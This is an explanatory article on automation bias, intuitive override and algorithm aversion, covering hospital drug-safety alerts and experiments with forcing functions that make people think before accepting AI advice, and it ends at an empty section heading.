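# Automation bias and intuitive override: whether algorithmic advice can make experts reconsider their first judgement

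## What automation bias and intuitive override are

Many professionals now make decisions using software that advises them but leaves the final choice to them. A doctor ordering a drug might see a warning that it interacts with another one, and a judge setting bail might see a score for the risk that the defendant will not return to court. The term "algorithmic advice" covers all such warnings, scores, recommendations and critiques.

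People can misuse algorithmic advice in two opposite ways. They may follow it when it is wrong, because following it spares them the work of checking. Psychologists call this automation bias. People rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of examining the evidence themselves. They may also keep their first judgement when the advice is better. An override is any final decision that departs from the advice, rightly or wrongly. An intuitive override rests on the expert's first impression rather than on evidence the algorithm lacked.

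That last condition matters because the designers wanted professionals to override some warnings. The doctor may know that this patient has taken both drugs together for years without harm, while the software has no record of it. Facts that the professional has and the algorithm lacks are called private information. Another doctor may dismiss the same warning out of alert fatigue, the habit of clicking warnings away unread after too many that did not matter. The hospital records both overrides the same way, so counting them reveals very little about the quality of anyone's judgement.

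### Two kinds of error in the flight simulator

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where computers had taken over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They defined the bias as relying on automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of staying alert and working through the available information. They divided the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt, either without checking the other instruments or despite what they show.

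*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment that isolates the effect. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and they pressed a button whenever one of 100 events required it. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

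Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Although the aid biased them, these students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve.

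On average the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still did what it recommended, so too much trust in its accuracy does not explain these errors. Students who felt they could hand responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more errors of both types.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either type of error. Nor did adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction or telling students during training that they must check each one. Only training that explained the two types of error and how they arise reduced commission errors, to 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, and it did not reduce omission errors.

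Part of the reason may be that commission errors have several causes. Some people never look at the gauge. Some look, notice the contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway. Others look without registering the reading. An instruction to verify mainly targets the first group. Omission errors are even harder to prevent, because nothing prompts people to verify and they have to keep monitoring even though the aid makes it feel unnecessary.

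### Overrides and the broken leg

Research on overrides starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a later meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, in which the formula did better in 63, the clinician in 8, and neither in 65.

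Meehl also described a case in which a person should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should predict that he won't go. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data, but here that one fact is enough to decide the prediction.

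The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, it almost completely determines the outcome, and the formula does not already include it. Most of what professionals see as exceptional fails to meet at least one of these conditions. A prisoner's sincerity at a parole hearing is hard to judge, and its link with later offending is weak at best. His long record is solid evidence, but the formula probably already includes it, so an official who adjusts for it would be counting it twice.

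In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. Kahneman and Klein recount an experiment that supports this. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He worked out statistically how each clinician weighted the scores, then applied those weights mechanically to new patients. The model of the clinician was almost always more accurate than the clinician. If insight had led the clinicians to depart from their usual weights, they would have been more accurate than their models, so the departures were mostly inconsistency.

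This evidence is limited because Goldberg's clinicians saw only test scores and could not discover exceptional facts that the formula left out. A professional who meets the patient or the family may well have information the algorithm lacks. Whether that information is good enough to justify departing from the advice is a separate question for each kind of work.

### When a first impression deserves trust

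Daniel Kahneman came to that question after a career spent showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein came to it after studying people whose intuition works. The fire commanders Klein studied seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plausible course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no flaw. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot infections before blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Kahneman and Klein both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory. Autopilot judgement is a convenient name for the everyday form of this, in which an expert sees a familiar pattern and judges quickly, out of habit, without deliberately checking.

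Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them, which takes long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. A burning building meets the first condition, but the future price of a single share does not. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them himself, and his hunches came true.

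The conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. An older review that the two authors discuss found expertise among livestock judges and test pilots, but poor performance among court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses and physicians appeared in both groups because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

An expert cannot tell from how an intuition feels which kind of task they are facing. Skilled and baseless intuitions both come to mind as a single answer that feels right, and confidence depends more on whether the evidence forms a coherent story than on whether the evidence is good. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure that he could foresee which candidates would make good officers, even after statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. So an expert's sense that a case is clear is poor evidence that overriding the advice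 is right.

Psychologists often describe automation bias and intuitive override with a dual-process account. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, draws on limited attention and, among other things, checks System 1's answers. On this account, an intuitive override is a System 1 answer that System 2 never checked, and automation bias is a similar lapse in which the unchecked answer comes from a machine. The same account is the basis for cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make users think before they see or accept advice.

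The main theoretical criticism, made by the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh in 2018, is that speed, effort, intention and awareness vary independently, so they do not form the two bundles the account describes. A practised driver, for instance, brakes without effort but on purpose. Some defenders of the account respond by defining slow thinking only by its demand on working memory. A more practical objection may matter more for the design of advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, argues that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and rejects the common view that fast thinking is the main cause. Training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. Slowing a doctor down helps if the doctor knows the answer but did not stop to recall it. If the doctor never learned to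 recognise the disease, only the content of the advice can help.

### Algorithm aversion

Some people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion when they reported a set of experiments in 2015. Participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a human, some watched both and some neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. Seeing the model's forecasts, errors included, made people less willing to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human.

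People react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a human one, which Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call asymmetrical forgiveness in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*. They list other causes of algorithm aversion, including a desire to stay in control, moral discomfort, and the belief that certain experts know things no algorithm could use. That belief is a general form of the broken-leg case. They also note that writers use the term "algorithm aversion" loosely, even where nobody knows whether the algorithm is better. Preferring human judgement is clearly a mistake only when the algorithm performs better. The opposite preference, called algorithm appreciation, can be just as mistaken.

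Aversion is an attitude to a source of advice. It overlaps with intuitive override, but an expert with nothing against software can still override it repeatedly, simply because her own answer came first and seemed sufficient.

Differences between the two situations may explain why Skitka's students obeyed an aid they underrated while Dietvorst's participants abandoned a model they had seen do well. The students were busy, and the aid saved them effort at every event. The forecasters had time to choose between two sources and had recently seen the model make mistakes. This explanation is plausible but untested. It suggests that the same person could show either failure, depending on their workload and how much effort the advice saves.

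### Why more agreement is not the goal

Experts can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, so a designer cannot simply try to make them follow advice more often. In an invented example, an expert judges 100 yes-or-no cases and software advises on each. The expert's first judgement and the advice are both right in 65 cases, only the advice is right in 20, only the first judgement in 10, and neither in 5. Since each answer is yes or no, the two conflict only in the 30 cases where one is right and the other wrong, and the outcome depends on what the expert does in those.

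| What the expert does | Right decisions | Good advice rejected | Correct first judgement given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the advice | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 85 | 0 | 10 |
| Switches in 30% of conflicts, at random | 78 | 14 | 3 |
| Switches in 60% of conflicts where the advice is right and 20% where it is wrong | 85 | 8 | 2 |
| Selects perfectly | 95 | 0 | 0 |

The expert in the fourth row is three times as likely to switch when the advice is right as when it is wrong. She still makes only as many right decisions as someone who accepts all the advice unread, although she ends up agreeing with it in 84 cases rather than all 100.

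If the expert switches in a share *a* of the conflicts where the advice is right and a share *b* of those where it is wrong, her score is 75 + 20*a* − 10*b*. To beat 85, *a* must exceed one half plus half of *b*. Even an expert who never accepts bad advice must therefore accept more than half of the good advice to score higher than the software alone. She can gain the ten points between 85 and 95 only through appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

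### Whether pairs beat the better partner

Real pairs seldom gain those points. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever partner was better on its own by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, the kind of task most professional advice concerns. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

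The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One study in the pool shows this contrast in two tasks with the same design and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

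Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice, but part of the pattern may arise without that difference in skill. In the earlier example of 100 cases, an expert who switches in 50% of the conflicts where the advice is right and 20% of those where it is wrong scores 83, two points below the software. If the two partners' strengths are exchanged, so that only the expert is right in 20 cases and only the advice is right in 10, the same switching rates give her 86. That is one point above her score without the advice, which is now higher than the software's. People who favour their own first answer lose little by it when they are more accurate than the software, but a lot when they are less accurate.

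Results varied widely around the average, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students doing laboratory tasks. The experiments also predate today's much stronger models, which have not necessarily removed the shortfall. Better models outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks the combination does worse than the AI alone. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%.

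Pooling human and machine diagnoses has done better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and machine diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two make different errors, which partly cancel out. Since the answer comes from the combined diagnoses, no single doctor has to decide whether to give up a first judgement.

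## Drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer, and software checks each order for safety problems before accepting it. Most of the checks are fixed rules, so this is one of the simplest forms of algorithmic advice. Doctors reject most of this advice, and hospitals have tried several ways to get them to pay attention.

### How the software checks an order

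The software compares a new order with the patient's record and a database of rules about drugs. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a typical system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. The system checked whether the patient was already on the drug, had a recorded allergy or bad reaction to it, or was taking something that interacted with it. A separate screen dealt with doses. The company that supplied the rules graded interactions by severity, and the hospital chose to show all but the mild ones.

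When the doctor tried to sign her orders, the warnings appeared in a new window, and she could not continue until she clicked "Override" or "Erase Order". Alerts that stop the user in this way are called interruptive. All the warnings about a drug shared one window, in the same font and colour, and she had to click again to see which medicines interacted and how seriously.

Many rules cover whole classes of drugs, so they also produce alerts for patients in little danger. A recorded allergy to morphine, for instance, can trigger an alert for codeine. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined a year of allergy alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug named in the patient's allergy record.

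### How often doctors override the alerts

Heleen van der Sijs led the introduction of a prescribing system at Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands. In her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), she recalls doctors admitting that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts. Her earlier review with three colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, except for warnings of serious overdoses, of which they overrode about a quarter. At one Boston hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

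Recent override rates are no lower. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. In Birmingham, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

Reviewers who check patients' charts often agree with the doctor's decision to override an alert, but how often depends heavily on the type of alert. In one primary-care study in the 2006 review, they agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. Becker's Hospital Review reports a study led by Karen Nanji at a 793-bed hospital, where doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. When the alert recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, only 2.2% of overrides were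 appropriate. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, which is too wide for a single average to be very useful.

A doctor may override an alert appropriately without having read it. In Birmingham, 70% of the allergy alerts were for a drug the patient had received before, and 52% were for a drug the patient had received since the hospital recorded the allergy. Most overrides of those alerts were probably right. But physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option.

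### How alert fatigue develops

A doctor new to the system may read every alert, but she finds that most either do not apply to her patient or tell her something she has already allowed for. After enough of these, she recognises the window before reading it and clicks "Override". This is autopilot judgement, triggered by the familiar pop-up rather than by anything about the patient. When an alert that matters appears in the same window, she overrides it too. She seldom finds out that she has missed one, because most overrides do no visible damage. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed only 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts.

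The habit can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 drug alerts a year. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reported a median close to that among primary-care clinicians in New York. If reading an alert and checking it against the patient's record takes her 30 seconds, doing so for every alert takes 500 minutes a year. The benefit depends on how many of the alerts should change her order.

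| Alerts that should change the order | Reading time per useful alert | Chance that 20 alerts in a row are all useless |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 2.5 minutes | 1% |
| 100 (10%) | 5 minutes | 12% |
| 20 (2%) | 25 minutes | 67% |
| 5 (0.5%) | 100 minutes | 90% |

Ignoring the alerts would be careless if 20% of them were useful. If only 2% are, she spends 25 minutes finding each useful one while other patients wait, and she will often see 20 useless alerts in a row. Dismissing them all would be right 98% of the time, but she would miss 20 useful alerts a year. If one of those could prevent a death, the hospital may well think checking them all is worth the 500 minutes. The example assumes that she cannot tell useful alerts from useless ones at a glance. If she could, she would have no reason to dismiss them all, so it matters that the Baltimore system hid the drug names behind another click.

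### Too many alerts, or too few useful ones

Doctors might dismiss alerts because they receive more than they have time to assess, in which case they would miss some even if every alert mattered. Or they might have learned that alerts seldom apply to their patients, in which case they would dismiss them even on a quiet day. If overload is the cause, removing some alerts should improve the response to all the others, whereas if low relevance is the cause, the response should improve only for the kinds of alert that have become more relevant.

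The Baltimore hospital ran something close to this test in January 2014, when it stopped showing interactions of intermediate severity. The share of orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, where the researchers could tell which alert the doctor was responding to, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, although both should have risen if overload had been lowering acceptance.

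Even the rise in acceptance of interaction warnings may not mean that doctors were paying more attention. If they had always accepted severe warnings more often than intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would raise the average acceptance rate without any change in behaviour. The study also compared a single hospital before and after the change, and one order in six there still set off an alert, so overload could have persisted.

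Ancker and colleagues compared 112 clinicians and found that those who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts. Their clearest results concern reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, which is consistent with overload. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders repeated for the same patient was associated with a 10% lower likelihood, which low relevance explains at least as well as overload. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what would be expected from overload. Acceptance of the drug alerts themselves was below 1%, too low to distinguish between overload and low relevance.

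The evidence therefore favours low relevance over fatigue as the reason doctors override drug alerts, though not decisively, and researchers rarely measure fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined it in a measurable way. They argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would point to fatigue. The Baltimore doctors accepted a fifth of allergy alerts but hardly any interaction alerts, so by that standard they were still telling the types apart. Prescribers in Birmingham look more fatigued, because they overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest.

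### Letting only the worst alerts interrupt

Many hospitals rank alerts by severity and let only the top tier interrupt the doctor. The traffic-light alerts of AI Consult, a tool used in Kenyan clinics, are similar. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, found in hospital records that doctors complied more often when alerts were tiered. Labelling the severity may not be enough on its own. When van der Sijs added a seriousness level to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts.

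A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives stronger evidence, because it measured the drugs patients received. Between September 2018 and September 2019 the units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the rate of such combinations given to patients fell by 12%. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

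Ranking alerts by severity has limits because the grade describes a pair of drugs, while the danger also depends on the patient's blood results, the dose and the length of treatment. Deciding which alerts to switch off is also hard, since one that a kidney specialist doesn't need may still inform a surgeon. Van der Sijs, in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found it problematic to switch alerts off across a whole hospital, because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

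### Requiring a response or a reason

Some systems require doctors to respond to an alert or explain why they overrode it, in the hope that this will make them reconsider. Some courts and agencies similarly require officials to give reasons for departing from a score. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested the weaker of the two requirements, a response, on 1,963 clinicians. The alert concerned combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group had to respond to it, while the other received a standard commercial alert that required no response.

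Clinicians who had to respond dropped the order after 25% of alerts, compared with 28% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It provided no evidence that requiring a response makes doctors reconsider their orders.

When prescribers must give a reason for overriding an alert, they can end up choosing one automatically. In Birmingham, they most often chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions", even though the alerts were about allergies, not drug interactions. At six US veterans' hospitals, prescribers seldom entered a justification that helped the pharmacist judge the risk. It is therefore hard to tell from the recorded reasons whether prescribers overrode an alert because they had information the system lacked or out of habit.

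### The hard stop that worked too well

A hard stop is an alert that the doctor cannot pass without changing the order or obtaining an exception. In August 2006, Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a near-hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. It covered warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions with proven clinical importance, so the alert was less likely than most to be irrelevant.

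According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to the new alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together. It displayed a message that the system could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia or by telephoning the pharmacy.

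The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, clinicians in the near-hard-stop group would have dropped about 26 orders, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more.

Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the doctors had probably been distracted partway through and never called the pharmacy. The university's ethics board had at first refused to approve the trial because the alert seemed so certain to work that it would be unethical to withhold it from the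 control group. The board then insisted on safety monitoring, which uncovered the delays, and it stopped the trial in February 2007, after about six months.

Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four patients was harmed as a result. But the delays were clinically important and a direct risk of the design. David Bates, a physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, judged that going without the antibiotic put patients in greater danger than the interaction did. The trial's main measure could not detect this problem because it could count both wisely choosing another antibiotic and forgetting to treat the infection as desired responses.

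The near-hard stop was almost impossible to ignore. It made doctors less likely to reject good advice but put patients at risk by making doctors more likely to give up a correct order. Doctors probably changed their behaviour because the alert took effort to get round, and it took the same effort whether or not they had a good reason to prescribe the combination. Strom recommended reserving hard stops for cases with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

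*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported that alerts improved prescribing. It also describes a second case like Strom's, in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

### Filtering out irrelevant alerts

If low relevance is the main problem, the software should use more of the patient data the hospital already has. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts by checking whether the patient has had the drug before. This check needs no machine learning, but a patient who has had a drug before did not necessarily tolerate it.

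Machine-learning systems go further by learning which warnings are worth showing. Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared one such system, MedAware, with its older rule-based system. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware gave close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, because it could be a total only if doctors had been accepting fewer than about one in 800 of the old alerts. If it is a rate, the total number of changes fell by roughly nine tenths, and the comparison does not show whether any of the lost changes mattered.

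MedAware also finds problems that the rules miss. At two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers checked a sample against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid.

There is still little evidence that such filters make patients safer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied another machine-learning system, MedGuard, prospectively but without a comparison group. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes filters that learn from each prescriber's past responses. These have proved feasible in single-hospital studies, but a filter trained on overrides will learn doctors' mistakes along with their good judgement. In Nanji's hospital, such a filter could have learned to hide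 the kidney warnings that doctors were almost always wrong to dismiss.

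## Experiments that make people think before accepting advice

Filters reduce the number of alerts a doctor sees, but she can still dismiss or obey the remaining ones without thinking. Even the near-hard stop in Philadelphia required only a telephone call or a recorded reason. A cognitive forcing function requires some thought about the decision itself. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a compulsory pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. These act while a person is deciding, whereas training tries to improve later decisions.

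Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice because, in several experiments, people had kept following wrong advice even when the AI explained its reasons. In some, the explanations made people follow it more. Designers had expected explanations to help people notice bad reasons. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is, taking the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, clearer explanations will not help until something makes people read them.

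### The meal experiment

The researchers recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 199. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing had roughly a 1% chance of getting both right.

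The advice came from a simulated AI, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It recognised the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one with little carbohydrate. Participants could catch the error by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of ingredients.

Some participants had no AI. Two comparison designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of the two also showed the AI's confidence level when it was low. The three forcing designs withheld the same advice and explanation at first. In one, participants had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they made their own decision first and could then update it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was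 processing the image. Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored meals in each, including three that the AI got wrong.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the two comparison designs, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
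| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately found the carbohydrate source in only 8% of meals, compared with about half for people without AI. The forcing designs recovered less than half of this loss. They reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. Over the whole two-part decision, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

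Forcing did not improve performance across all the meals, probably because it made people slightly worse on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that people found the source in those meals about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% of the time with forcing. Such meals were three times as common as the others, so the small loss on them cancelled most of the large gain on the rest. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly describes forcing as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the expert would switch less often both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, becoming more sceptical without getting much better at choosing when to be sceptical.

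At these rates, forcing people to think about every case improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. That figure is rough, since it depends on a five-point difference that may be partly chance, and people would probably behave differently with a better or worse AI. Still, the more accurate the AI becomes, the harder it is to justify a forcing function on every decision. A hospital might still want one if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. In the meal experiment, people would have been right in 75% of meals instead of 57% if they had accepted the AI's choice of ingredient every time.

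### Who liked the forcing designs, and who gained from them

The experiment's best-known result is that, when the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least and found hardest. This result comes from correlations, and the average ratings differed less than it suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but liking and trust did not differ significantly between forcing and immediate advice.

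Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between protecting people from wrong advice and giving them a tool they will accept. Part of the correlation may instead arise because participants who noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less. Either way, a hospital that chose the design its doctors preferred could easily pick the one that let the most errors through.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, a stable personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People low in it tend to judge information by surface cues, such as the authority of its source. Participants answered four questions about it, and the researchers split them at the median score. The high-scoring half did better overall, finding the carbohydrate source in 67% of meals, compared with 44% for the low-scoring half.

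On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the high half's rate of finding the carbohydrate source from 8% to 29%, and the low half's from 9% to 26%. For the full decision, the high half improved from 2% to 11%, while the low half's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already do well, and could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they tested each half separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not establish that the gains differ. The two halves gained almost equally in finding the carbohydrate source.

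Enjoying thinking did not protect people from automation bias either. With immediate advice, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half, largely because the other half more often made a different mistake of their own. Those who enjoyed thinking more also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, while the other half rated the two about the same.

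### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

Later researchers have tried gentler ways to make people think. One is a partial explanation, which leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises an experiment on partial explanations that de Jong and three colleagues published in 2025. Need for cognition again affected how much people benefited, as did the difficulty of the task. Participants engaged with the forcing function when they felt able to reason the problem out, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

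This fits Sánchez's point that slowing doctors down cannot give them knowledge they never had. It also suggests that forcing people to think works best on problems of middling difficulty, which they can solve but would rather not. But people decide whether to engage based on how capable they feel, which Kahneman and Klein found to be a poor guide to skill.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied longer AI output, where the user has to judge a whole approach rather than a single answer. Their 214 participants each spent about an hour on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the language model GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the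 draft.

Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing function, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either prompt is better than none. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts.

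A statistical model in the appendix conflicts with the main results. After adjusting for the participants' characteristics and the task, it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order. The assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The model also shows participants judging flawed drafts correctly more often than sound ones, while the main results show the opposite. Both reversals would occur if the model had accidentally counted accurate answers as inaccurate, but that is only a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment offers little support for the prompts.

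Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions prompt might help. One interviewee had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. The prompt led this person back to a step in the plan that relied on information missing from the source document. In the main experiment, participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so ratings were again a poor measure of protection, this time because they were too high.

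### Tools that withhold a recommendation

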